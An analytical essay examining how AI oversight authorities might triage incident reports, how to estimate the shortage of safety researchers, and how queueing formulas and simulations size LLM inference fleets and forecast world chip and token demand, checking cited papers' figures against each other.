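Authorities will also receive reports of problems from users and researchers. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates an authority that can't keep up with them. In an average month, it receives 25 reports from online communities, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. An expert report takes about five times as much work as a community one, so the 12% of reports that come from experts make up 35% of the work.

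Cebrian and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 15 months for each of four rules for choosing reports. The simulated authority watches for three months and then gets enough staff to handle half the average work that arrived. Its load, the ratio of incoming work to what staff can handle, is therefore 2, and a backlog is certain. Work and damage are measured in arbitrary units.

| Rule | Average work per report handled | Average potential damage |
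|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 8.6 | 181 |
| Random | 8.2 | 205 |
| Highest priority first | 11.2 | 559 |
| Priority, balanced across types of risk | 9.7 | 458 |

Under the priority rule, the authority handles reports with about three times as much potential damage as under first come, first served. But those reports also take 30% more work, so it handles about 16 a month instead of 21. Per unit of work, the priority rule covers 2.4 times as much potential damage, and the balanced rule does nearly as well.

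The priority rule may not make the best use of the staff's time. As written, it picks the set of reports with the highest total priority that fits the month's capacity, which would favour reports that take little work. But the work per report rose, so the program seems to have taken the reports with the highest scores first, regardless of how much work each required.

Cebrian and colleagues then let the choice of rule affect who sends reports. Sources whose reports get attention send more, and ignored ones send fewer. Under rules that favour high-priority reports, experts report more and the public reports less, while problems such as poor content moderation return because nobody deals with them. The equations assume that sources react this way, so the simulation shows how such a spiral could develop but isn't evidence that it would.

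The test on real data has a similar limit. It used about 152,000 ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, but calculated both the work and the damage from toxicity scores assigned by software. Data from a real authority would provide a much stronger test, especially of the assumption that staff can handle half the work. The number of incoming reports is also very uncertain. The paper's scenarios for AI incidents worldwide in 2030 range from fewer than today to more than 2,500 a month.

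### The shortage of safety researchers

A shortage of safety researchers is the number needed minus the number available, and neither is as well defined as a number of chips. The sampling formula starts from a chosen probability of detection, but nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make an AI system safe, so estimates of how many are needed have to start from something like a ratio.

Suppose 10,000 people work on AI and the target is one safety researcher for every ten of them, or 1,000. If 400 people work full-time on preventing severe harm from AI, the shortage is 600. A broader count that could be just as accurate might also include academics who study robustness, fairness or how models work internally. If that brought the total to 1,200, there would be a surplus of 200.

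Growth rates matter just as much. If the need grows by 30% a year and the narrow count by 20%, the shortage reaches about 2,700 after five years. If the narrow count grows by 50% a year instead, the shortage disappears in six to seven years. A small field can easily grow that fast for a while, so its recent growth is a poor guide to the next decade.

Subtracting one headcount from another also treats researchers as interchangeable. If 20 of the 400 are experienced enough to direct a project and each can supervise five others, only 100 of the remaining 380 have a supervisor. Training another 200 beginners would mostly add to the number without one. Helping ten researchers become supervisors would put 50 more people to work. A shortage of computing can also limit how many researchers can work, if their experiments need it.

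Rough ratios are still useful for setting budgets. If a company reserves a tenth of its research posts for safety, the commitment grows with the company and outsiders can check it, as long as the company doesn't change what counts as a safety post. The nuclear rule of one-sixth of a man-year per reactor is just as crude, but it set a limit on routine inspection time that governments and the agency knew in advance.

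An inaccurate ratio can also be enough to make a decision. A funder considering a course for 50 new researchers can decide without knowing whether the shortage is 600 or 2,700, but still needs to know whether the broad count is the right one and whether there are enough supervisors for 50 more people.

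## How many chips are needed to serve a model's users

Manufacturers publish their chips' speeds, so the number of chips a service needs looks easier to estimate than the number of safety researchers. The simplest method is to divide the FLOP needed each second to serve users' requests by the FLOP/s of one chip.

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters, and requests that average 805 tokens of prompt and 805 tokens of answer. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a request takes about 2.58 × 10¹³ FLOP. An A100 has a peak of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 1,000 requests a second would need

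$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 2.58 \times 10^{13}}{3 \times 10^{14}} \approx 86 \text{ chips}$$

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (Nie, Si and Zhou, 2026) reports that a real A100 completed 3.39 requests a second on this workload. At that rate, serving 1,000 requests a second takes at least 296 chips.

Assuming a hardware utilization of 29% would correct the estimate for this workload, but not for others. Nie and colleagues also tested prompts twice as long as answers, and answers twice as long as prompts, while keeping the average total at about 1,610 tokens. The division gives 86 chips in both cases, but the measured rates imply 274 chips for the longer prompts and 337 for the longer answers.

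### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The mix of prompt and answer tokens matters because a language model processes them differently. In the first phase, called prefill, it reads the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory at every step of writing. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured fetching speed of about 3.13 terabytes a second for an H100. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, which the H100 fetches in 5.1 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so a chip that writes for a single user spends nearly all its time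 waiting for memory. Reading a 1,000-token prompt takes the same 5.1 milliseconds of fetching but 16 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the arithmetic determines how long reading takes.

Serving software makes writing more efficient by handling many users in one step, so that each fetch of the parameters produces a token for all of them. On these figures, the arithmetic would take as long as the fetching at about 316 users. Memory often fills up before that. For every token of text in progress, the chip stores numbers that it will need for later tokens. These numbers are called the key-value cache, or KV cache. *FleetOpt* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the cache for Llama-3-70B takes 320 KB per token. At that size, a single request of 64,000 tokens occupies 20.5 GB. The chip also has to fetch this cache at every step, which slows the writing further.

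Reading prompts and writing answers interfere with each other when they share a chip. A long prompt delays every answer in the same step, so software usually splits prompts into chunks and reads them between writing steps. A formula with one utilization figure for reading and another for writing doesn't capture this interference. *Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026) tested a formula of that kind on six models. For most of them, its estimate of the time before a user sees the first token of an answer was off by more than 100%.

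### A capacity formula tested on real chips

Nie and colleagues base their formula on memory instead of FLOP. A request takes up more memory with every token, and releases it all at the end. Its total use is the number of tokens it holds in memory, added up over all the steps it takes. For a prompt of s tokens in chunks of ŝ, followed by an answer of o tokens, the total is

$$g = (\hat{s} + 2\hat{s} + \dots + s) + \big[(s+1) + (s+2) + \dots + (s+o)\big]$$

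If the chip has room for M tokens and a step takes b seconds, the most requests it can complete per second is

$$\mu = \frac{M}{b\,E[g]}$$

where E[g] is the average of g. When λ requests arrive each second, the service needs at least λ/μ chips to stop its backlog from growing without limit.

For example, a prompt of 1,024 tokens in two chunks and an answer of 1,000 tokens give a g of about 1.53 million. The A100 in the experiments had memory for 131,000 tokens and took 0.0372 seconds per step, so it could complete 2.3 such requests a second. Doubling the answer to 2,000 tokens raises the token count by 49% but memory use by 165%, because the earlier tokens stay in memory while the chip writes the extra ones. Dividing FLOP would miss most of that increase.

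The formula came within 10% of the measured rate in every test. All the tests used Llama-3-8B on A100 chips.

| Workload | Measured requests per second | Formula | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers equally long | 3.39 | 3.26 | 3.7% |
| Prompts twice as long | 3.65 | 3.96 | 8.4% |
| Answers twice as long | 2.97 | 2.90 | 2.3% |
| Change from long prompts to long answers halfway | 3.14 | 3.39 | 7.9% |
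| Questions about long documents | 0.61 | 0.56 | 8.0% |
| Eight chips, prompts and answers equally long | 26.71 | 25.81 | 3.4% |

An 8% error can still be a problem if the formula underestimates the number of chips needed. When prompts are twice as long as answers, a planner who used the formula to aim for a 90% load would end up at 97.5%.

The formula's accuracy also depends on timing the steps on the workload being predicted. Nie and colleagues timed each workload separately, and the step time varied from 0.034 to 0.043 seconds. If they had used the first workload's 0.0372 seconds throughout, the formula would have given 4.57 requests a second for the long prompts, 25% too many. A company can time its steps on a few chips before it rents thousands, but not for a product that has no users yet.

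The formula predicts when a backlog will grow, but not how long users will wait. In the experiments, queues stayed short even at about 90% load. The single chip usually had at most five requests waiting, and the eight chips together had at most 13. But those runs capped prompts and answers at 1,600 tokens each. Traffic records cited in *GAUSS* (2026) show that real requests vary more in length and come in bursts, so waits could be longer at the same load.

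### Splitting the chips between reading and writing

Some services use separate pools of chips for reading prompts and writing answers, which stops long prompts from delaying other people's answers. Nie and colleagues' formula doesn't cover this arrangement, but a model by Pandey and colleagues does.

Let P be the chip-seconds it takes to read an average prompt, and Q the chip-seconds it takes to write an average answer. With m chips for reading and n for writing, the slower pool sets the pace:

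$$\text{requests per second} = \min\left(\frac{m}{P}, \frac{n}{Q}\right)$$

This is highest when m/n equals P/Q. If P is 0.2 and Q is 0.6, a quarter of the chips should read. With eight chips, the results are:

| Chips for reading | Chips for writing | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.7 |

Predicting P and Q takes most of the effort. Pandey and colleagues calculate them from the model's design and the chip's properties, including how many users fit in memory and how much of the chip each operation keeps busy. On H100 chips, their predicted step times were off by about 9% on average. On the newer GB300, the error was 20% for reading and 17% for writing. A simple formula using only the chip's peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth was off by 40% to 58%.

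These errors matter less for choosing a split than for predicting speed. If P and Q are both 20% too high, the predicted number of requests is too low but the best ratio of chips is unchanged. Pandey and colleagues tried every split of an eight-chip H100 machine for two models and three workloads. Their method picked the best split in all six cases, although its throughput predictions had median errors of 3.7% to 27%. AIConfigurator, a planning tool that uses measured times for each operation, also picked the best split in all six.

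The test was fairly easy, since there were only seven splits to choose from, and in two of the six cases the best split had the smallest possible reading pool. Pandey and colleagues also timed steps on a rack of 72 GB300 chips, which can be split in many more ways, but they didn't test splits there. Their model also assumes a steady, heavy load. A company whose users switch from long documents to short questions in the evening would need a different split at night. According to the model, keeping one ratio for all the workloads they considered would lose 41–43% of the throughput on the worst-affected workload.

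Planners also disagree about how much time to allow for moving a request's cache from one pool to the other. Pandey and colleagues put it at about 1% of the computing time on chips with fast links. In *INFERENCE-FLEET-SIM*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiply the reading time by 1.8 to allow for it. In one of their examples, this gives a first-token delay of 162 milliseconds, so they conclude that separate pools can't meet a limit of 100 milliseconds. Without the multiplier, the delay would be 90 milliseconds, and the split fleet would meet the limit and cost a third less than the fleet they recommend.

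### A fleet that passed the formula and failed the simulation

Inference-fleet-sim, the planning tool that Chen and colleagues describe in that paper, estimates delays as well as capacity. It uses a formula to find promising fleets and then checks the best ones in a discrete-event simulation. The first-token delay has three parts:

$$\text{delay} = \text{wait for room in memory} + \text{time to read the prompt} + \text{one writing step}$$

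The Erlang C formula and the variability factor together give the wait. The *Simulation Model Reference* in vLLM Semantic Router's documentation counts each place for a request in a chip's memory as one server.

Chen and colleagues report that the formula overestimates the P99 delay for chat by 8–14%, which is an error on the safe side. But in another result from the same paper, for 40 chips serving a chat workload, the formula underestimated the P99 delay, giving 7.9 milliseconds when the simulation gave 35. The likely reason is that vLLM Semantic Router's *Capacity Planning Scenarios* defines the P99 delay as the P99 wait plus the average reading time. When hardly anyone has to wait, the formula therefore gives roughly the average reading time, which is too low for users with the longest prompts. The error didn't affect the decision, because both figures were far below the limit of 500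 milliseconds.

In one of the paper's examples, a fleet of 24 H100 chips serves AI coding agents, whose requests vary widely in length. The fleet received 20 requests a second, a load of about 30%. By the formula, it met its P99 limit of 1,000 milliseconds, but its simulated P99 was 1,052. Adding one chip and splitting the fleet into two pools, with 2 chips for short requests and 23 for long ones, cut the P99 to 17 milliseconds for short requests and 147 for long ones, and raised the cost by 4%.

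This is weak evidence that formulas fail for agents. Chen and colleagues made up the agent workload, the fleet missed its limit by only 5%, and they didn't test any of it on real chips. The paper also gives several different delays for what looks like the same fleet of 25 chips.

| Fleet | How it assigns requests | Simulated or reported P99 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 chips in one pool | Any chip | 1,052 ms |
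| 2 + 23 chips | By length | 17 ms and 147 ms |
| 2 + 23 chips, in a later comparison | By length | 495 ms |
| 2 + 23 chips, in a later comparison | At random | 292 ms |

The second and third rows can't both be right if they describe the same fleet. If 99% of short requests take less than 17 milliseconds and 99% of long ones take less than 147 milliseconds, then at least 99% of all requests take less than 147 milliseconds. The lower figures may come from the definition that uses the average reading time.

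The last row counts against the paper's explanation. Chen and colleagues argue that a single request can hold its place for five minutes and block the ones behind it, so long requests must be kept apart from short ones. But random assignment, which mixes them, gave the lowest P99 in the comparison.

### Queueing or prompt reading?

The paper doesn't separate the 1,052 milliseconds into waiting and reading time, but its inputs allow a rough check. By the tool's rules, an H100 in this fleet can hold 32 requests at a time, so 24 chips have 768 places. At a load of 30%, about 230 are taken on average. If requests arrive independently, that number has a standard deviation of √230, or about 15, however much the requests vary in length. It would have to rise 35 standard deviations above its average to fill all 768 places. The simulation also sends each request to the least busy chip in its pool,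 so one chip shouldn't fill up while others have room. Almost no requests should have to queue, even when one lasts five minutes, because it would hold only one place.

Reading a long prompt takes a long time even without a queue. In the tool's model, an H100 reads 1,024 tokens per step, and each step takes 4 milliseconds plus 0.32 milliseconds for each request in progress. A prompt of 65,536 tokens takes 64 steps, or 276 milliseconds if the chip is handling no other requests and 911 milliseconds if it is full. Prompt reading therefore probably explains more of the delay than queueing does, though it may not explain all of it at a 30% load.

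Adding chips shortens the time a prompt waits in the queue, but not the time a chip takes to read it. In another example from Chen and colleagues, reading alone took 300–600 milliseconds, which can use up the whole 500-millisecond limit. A planner with that problem needs faster chips, shorter prompts or a looser limit.

In *FleetOpt*, which has the same lead authors, waiting is negligible in large fleets. The number of chips is then λ/(0.85μ), where 0.85 is the highest load the planner allows. Chen and colleagues checked the formula's predicted loads against inference-fleet-sim and found that they agreed to within 3%. This check is another inverse crime, because the formula and the simulation use the same assumptions about how long requests take.

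### What counts as a chip

A larger problem is that the tool appears to price a group of eight chips as one chip. The served model, Llama-3-70B, takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter and doesn't fit on an 80 GB chip. According to the tool's documentation, the H100 settings describe eight chips working together. The assumed step time of 4 milliseconds is consistent with this, since fetching 140 GB would take eight chips about 5.6 milliseconds and one chip about 45. But the prices are for single chips, so the fleet of "24 chips" appears to need 192, at about $6.8 million a year instead of $845,000.

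This doesn't change the comparison between 24 and 25, since both use the same unit, but it would change a budget far more than any refinement of the queue formula would.

The case for separate pools also depends on how the software manages memory. Chen and colleagues assume that it reserves enough memory for each request to reach the longest length its pool accepts. A unit can then hold 128 requests of up to 8,192 tokens but only 16 of up to 65,536, so sending short requests to their own pool saves a lot of memory. For 1,000 chat requests a second from a Microsoft Azure trace, *FleetOpt* gives 284 chips for a single pool and 174 for two. But those requests average 1,588 tokens, so the single pool reserves about 41 times as much memory as the average request uses. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, adds memory in small blocks as the text grows, which could eliminate much of the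 saving.

The simulation can also mislead. In another example, the operator cuts a 40-chip fleet's power use by 40% by letting each chip handle fewer requests at a time. The formula predicts a backlog that grows without end, while the simulated P99 is 190 milliseconds, well within the limit. But the simulation covers only about 75 seconds of traffic, so the backlog has little time to build up. The documentation recommends the 40% cut for events lasting 15 to 60 minutes, and for events that long the formula is the safer guide.

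### Spare capacity for failed hardware

Every estimate so far assumes that all the chips work. Inference-fleet-sim allows for failures by dividing the number of units by the share that is working at a typical moment:

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + \text{failures per day} \times \text{days to repair}}$$

In records from one of Meta's clusters, each machine failed 0.0065 times a day on average. If every repair takes two days, the fraction of machines working at any time, A, is 0.987. To keep 25 units working, a fleet then needs 25/0.987, or 26 after rounding up. One rule of thumb for H100 chips uses 0.95 for A, which gives 27.

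Dividing by A accounts for the average number of failures but not the spread. If units fail independently, a fleet of 26 has fewer than 25 working 4.4% of the time, or about 16 days a year. With 27 units, that falls to 0.5%. Even a planner who has promised to meet a limit 99% of the time usually doesn't need the 27th unit, because the fleet already has spare capacity for busy moments. If 25 units run at a load of 85%, losing one raises the load to 89%, which lengthens waits a little but doesn't create a backlog that keeps growing. Spare units matter more when failures share a cause, such as a power fault that stops a whole rack.

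### Which quantities a formula predicts well

Formulas are accurate for memory and average capacity but much less accurate for delays. The first-token delay is hard to predict even with a good simulation. Guhathakurta and colleagues built one at IBM and tested it against 36 experiments on real chips. The table compares its errors with those of the two formulas.

| Quantity | Method | Typical error against real chips |
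|---|---|---|
| Room for the KV cache | Pandey and colleagues' formula | 3.5–5% |
| Requests per second at capacity | Nie and colleagues' formula | 2–8% |
| Time per step | Pandey and colleagues' formula | 9–20% |
| Time to complete a request, average | IBM simulation | 6.7% |
| Time to complete a request, P99 | IBM simulation | 9.2% |
| First-token delay, average | IBM simulation | 17.6% |
| First-token delay, P99 | IBM simulation | 29.0% |

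Against errors of this size, a simulated P99 of 1,052 milliseconds doesn't show that a fleet would miss a limit of 1,000.

Delays are hardest to predict when a fleet is nearly full. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) compares another simulation with three real A100 chips at loads from 7% to 181% of capacity. The simulation's average error in first-token delay was 3.5% below capacity, 28.5% around capacity and 5.2% in overload. Well below capacity, there is hardly any queue. In overload, the backlog grows at a steady rate that depends mostly on average capacity. Around capacity, small differences in timing determine whether a queue forms. Companies that want few idle chips tend to move towards this range.

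A formula that ignores queueing can fail much more badly. Guhathakurta and colleagues used four planning tools to find the cheapest way to serve Llama-2-70B at 5 requests a second, with an average first-token delay of at most 300 milliseconds, and tested the recommendations on H100 chips. LLM-Optimizer, which uses a formula for one request at a time, recommended two setups and predicted a delay of 284 milliseconds for both. The measured average delays were over 450 seconds, and only 12% and 48% of requests finished within half an hour. IBM's simulation recommended four chips and predicted 46 milliseconds. The measured delays were 96 and 112 milliseconds, more than double the prediction but well within the limit.

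The worse of LLM-Optimizer's two setups fell short because the tool had limited it to 8 requests at a time. The number of chips wasn't the problem, since the better setup also had four. At 5 requests a second, about 28 are normally in progress, so each takes about 5.6 seconds. With only 8 in progress, the setup can complete about 1.4 requests a second, so requests arrive about 3.5 times as fast as it can handle them. The measured rate was 1.3 requests a second. A planner could have rejected the setup before renting any chips by dividing 8 by 5.6.

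## Forecasting the world's demand for chips and tokens

A company that sizes its own fleet can count the requests it gets. Nobody can count the whole world's, so forecasters usually multiply four guesses:

$$\text{compute} = \text{users} \times \text{tasks per user} \times \text{tokens per task} \times \text{FLOP per token}$$

Suppose a billion people each give an AI system ten tasks a day, and each task takes 2,000 tokens, counting prompt and answer. A model that uses 32 billion parameters per token needs 64 billion FLOP per token. The total is 1.28 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at 25% utilization the work requires about 60,000 of them.

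If the true value of each of the four factors is 1.5 times the guess, the world needs 1.5⁴, or about five, times as many chips as forecast. If the errors are independent and each guess is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, the errors cancel exactly three times in eight, and all four go in the same direction only one time in eight. But if one cause pushes all four factors up together, the forecast is always off by a factor of about five.

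### Why the factors move together

Price is one such cause. Suppose better software cuts the compute per token by 60% and providers cut their prices by the same amount. A forecaster who holds usage fixed will predict that the world needs 60% fewer chips. How wrong that is depends on the price elasticity ε, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. For large price changes, total compute changes by a factor of

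$$0.4^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

The world needs 37% less compute if the elasticity is 0.5, the same amount as before if it is 1, and 58% more if it is 1.5. How many chips to buy therefore depends heavily on the elasticity.

Recent prices suggest that usage has responded strongly to falling token prices. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's interim chief executive Colette Kress said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Over a similar period, chips remained scarce enough that customers renewing multiyear rentals of older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. These prices don't measure the elasticity, because models also improved and people found new uses for them, which would have raised demand at any price.

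Agents also increase demand for tokens. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that agentic work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. An agent's prompts also get longer as it works, because each step takes in the text accumulated so far, and longer prompts raise the compute and memory needed for each new token.

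Simply multiplying by 15 may still give too high a figure. SemiAnalysis points out that agents reuse most of their prompt from one step to the next, and a provider that caches the earlier text doesn't have to process it again. A reused prompt token takes far less compute than a new one, but the token count includes both.

### Epoch's comparison of supply and demand

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) avoided some of these problems by starting from supply. It estimated how many tokens per second the world's newest NVIDIA chips could produce if they all served the same model, then compared the result with rough estimates of demand.

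The reference model was Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch's index. It has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. The chips were the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025, in racks of 72. Together they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch's basic request had a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, a common size in speed tests. The average request on OpenRouter is slightly shorter, with a prompt of about 6,000 tokens and an answer of about 800. Epoch also tried prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, and prompts of 128,000.

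A rack does arithmetic and moves data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. If a GB200 rack serves B users together, the time to read all their prompts and write all their answers is

$$t = \max\left(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B\right) \text{ milliseconds}$$

The first term covers arithmetic and the second covers data movement. Most of the 869 milliseconds are spent fetching parameters. With 100 users, fetching dominates and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, the two terms are equal and it generates 667,000. Adding users beyond that only makes each of them wait longer.

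Epoch then allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. After also modeling attention in more detail, Epoch estimated 610,000 tokens a second per rack.

Real racks are slower than the uncalibrated formula predicts. Epoch calibrated the formula on 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design, and found that it had overestimated their speed by a factor of five on average. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Calibration lowered the estimate for a full rack only to 400,000, about what the 65% alone would give, because arithmetic is the main limit at that scale. But the fastest test runs used setups much smaller than a full rack, so the headline figure extrapolates beyond the data.

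At 400,000 output tokens a second each, 27,000 GB200 racks would produce 10.8 billion tokens a second. The 21,000 GB300 racks have 1.5 times the arithmetic speed and would add about 12.6 billion. Epoch rounds the total to 20 billion output tokens a second. The last column below adds the prompt tokens that the chips would read in the same second.

| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
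|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Epoch had only proxies for demand. One was an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch concluded that the chips could serve all of this with Kimi K2.6, "at least in our short- and medium-context settings". The qualification seems to come from comparing demand for 5 billion tokens of every kind with capacity for 0.5 billion output tokens. Measured against the last column, worldwide use would take up only 3–8% of capacity, even with the longest prompts. The real margin was smaller, because many of these chips train models or serve larger ones than Kimi.

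The other proxy was what software engineers might use. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day, assuming their prompts were 25 times as long as the answers. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi. If the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

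Epoch noted that Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200 and GB300, would struggle to serve all of this demand with the longest prompts. But longer prompts also use up a fixed budget faster, which reduces the number of tokens demanded. At the prices Epoch's figures imply, $300 buys about 6.7 million output tokens with 128,000-token prompts, so the top of the demand range falls from 4 billion to 1.1 billion and the bottom falls to about 30 million. The capacity of 500 million is within that range, so whether there is a shortage depends on whether engineers' usage is closer to that of Meta's average employee or Apple's heaviest permitted user.

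### Growth rates and what they leave out

Epoch estimated that the chips' total arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold, and used the slower rate for supply. Google's token count and Exponential View's total were both growing about tenfold a year. If those rates continue, the ratio of demand to supply will grow 2.9-fold a year, and Epoch concluded that a "compute crunch" was likely near.

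If demand grows fast enough to overtake supply, the timing depends on the starting levels. With 25,000-token prompts, demand that starts at 4 billion output tokens a second would reach the 6 billion limit in less than five months. Demand that starts at 200 million would take just over three years.

Epoch AI warned that its demand figures don't show how large the models were or whether prompts were getting longer. Prices had also changed. The analysis left out improvements in serving efficiency, which had probably made much of the growth in tokens possible by letting smaller models do the work.

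That last omission could reverse the conclusion. If tokens grow tenfold but the compute per token falls by a factor of 2.9, the compute needed grows only 3.4-fold and supply keeps up. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports a later Epoch estimate that AI at a fixed level of performance gets 13 times cheaper each year, based on the cost of answering questions on a single science test. If users were content with a fixed level, there would be no shortage. But many of them spend the savings on better models, and nobody has measured how many.

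The evidence since May is mixed. Epoch expected tokens from large models to become more expensive, but the average token price fell. That average may have fallen because users moved to smaller models, which Epoch also expected. The rise in chip rents fits a shortage better, and it began before the forecast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had already put the year's increase in the price of a chip-hour at about 30%.

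### Counting memory as well as arithmetic

In November 2026 Epoch replaced peak FLOP/s with the Inference Performance Index, a broader measure of what chips can do for agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

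Epoch's May figures for Kimi K2.6 show why memory matters. The cache takes about 35 KB per token, so one such request fills 9.2 GB. A GB300 can read 8 TB a second, enough to fetch that cache about 870 times. If it has to fetch the cache for every token it generates, it can serve about 25 users at 35 tokens a second each, however fast its arithmetic is.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their total capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, while their peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even a perfect forecast of growth in computing power, used to predict agent capacity, would have underestimated it by 43% after one year.

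Most of the difference came from new chips, according to a Russian account of the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Blackwell chips supplied 73% of agent capacity but only half of peak computing power, so they had about 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of peak computing power as other chips. In Epoch's model, one GB300 is equal to eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than their peak speeds suggest. A company that compared only their FLOP/s could easily buy the wrong one.

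The index also leaves out some factors, including how mature each chip's software is. When Epoch checked the index with a newer model, Kimi K3, GB300s reached about half the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would still be right. But if H200s, which have been around longer, reached 80% of their predicted throughput, a GB300 would equal five of them instead of eight.

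Extending the 4.6-fold growth would probably give too high a forecast. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and in Epoch's model the next generation, Vera Rubin, has only 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per chip. Koparkar reports that NVIDIA's own tests found up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on agents' coding work. The last two figures use different units, and the 30-fold gain is the most favourable case, but a planner's forecast would depend heavily on which one they took as the general rate of progress.

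The change matters less for Epoch's May conclusion. Replacing 3.4 with 4.6 means the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9, which delays the crunch but doesn't prevent it.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) and are specific enough to check. They are in H100-equivalents, the total speed of all AI chips divided by the speed of one H100.

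Dean started from what factories could make. The tightest limits were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the fast memory itself. Dean expected both to expand twofold a year but lost a factor of 1.2 to the growing difficulty of making each chip, which left about 1.65. Chips would also become 1.35 times as efficient each year:

$$1.65 \times 1.35 \approx 2.2$$

Dean's full forecast was that the world's stock of chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million in 2026 and 100 million in 2027. The table compares the forecasts for the end of 2025 with Epoch AI's later estimates. The forecasts for Google, Meta and xAI add the purchases Dean projected for 2025 to the chips each company already had. The OpenAI forecast applies Dean's growth rate for the leading company, 3.4-fold a year.

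| End of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Google | 4.0 million | 5 million |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.6–0.7 million |
| OpenAI (mostly rented) | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |

Whether the world forecast was too low or too high depends on when a chip is counted. Dean based the total on chips produced, so the 20 million sold is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the forecast was 10% too low.

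It got that close partly because two errors offset each other. Epoch's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies about 6.7 million at the start of the year, so Dean's starting figure of 8.5 million was too high. Dean's growth rate was too low, and that error will matter more each year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate the stock would reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million a year later, well above Dean's 40 million and 100 million.

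Extrapolating past growth in the stock would probably have led to the opposite mistake, a forecast that was too high. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge in sales in 2023. Dean could tell from production limits that the surge wouldn't last, though the limits were looser than Dean's forecast assumed.

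The forecasts for individual companies were less accurate. Dean relied on xAI's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on servers in 2025, but xAI ended the year with less than half the predicted capacity. In 2026 xAI rented an entire data centre to Anthropic. Dean also assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would lead in 2027, but according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

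Spending has far exceeded the forecast. Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres worldwide in 2026. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of five technology companies at $230 billion in the third quarter, or $920 billion at a yearly rate. That figure includes some spending unrelated to AI, but it leaves out other companies that buy chips.

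### Censored demand

Records of how many chips or tokens people used can't show how many they wanted. Demand is censored when supply limits cut off part of it, so that usage data show only the smaller of the two:

$$\text{recorded use} = \min(\text{demand}, \text{capacity})$$

Suppose that demand triples every year, from 80 units to 240 to 720, while capacity doubles from 100 to 200 to 400. Use cannot exceed capacity, so recorded use is 80, 200 and 400. In the last year, recorded use doubles because capacity does. A forecaster who projects demand from these figures and advises building enough to meet it will recommend doubling capacity again, and the shortage will get worse.

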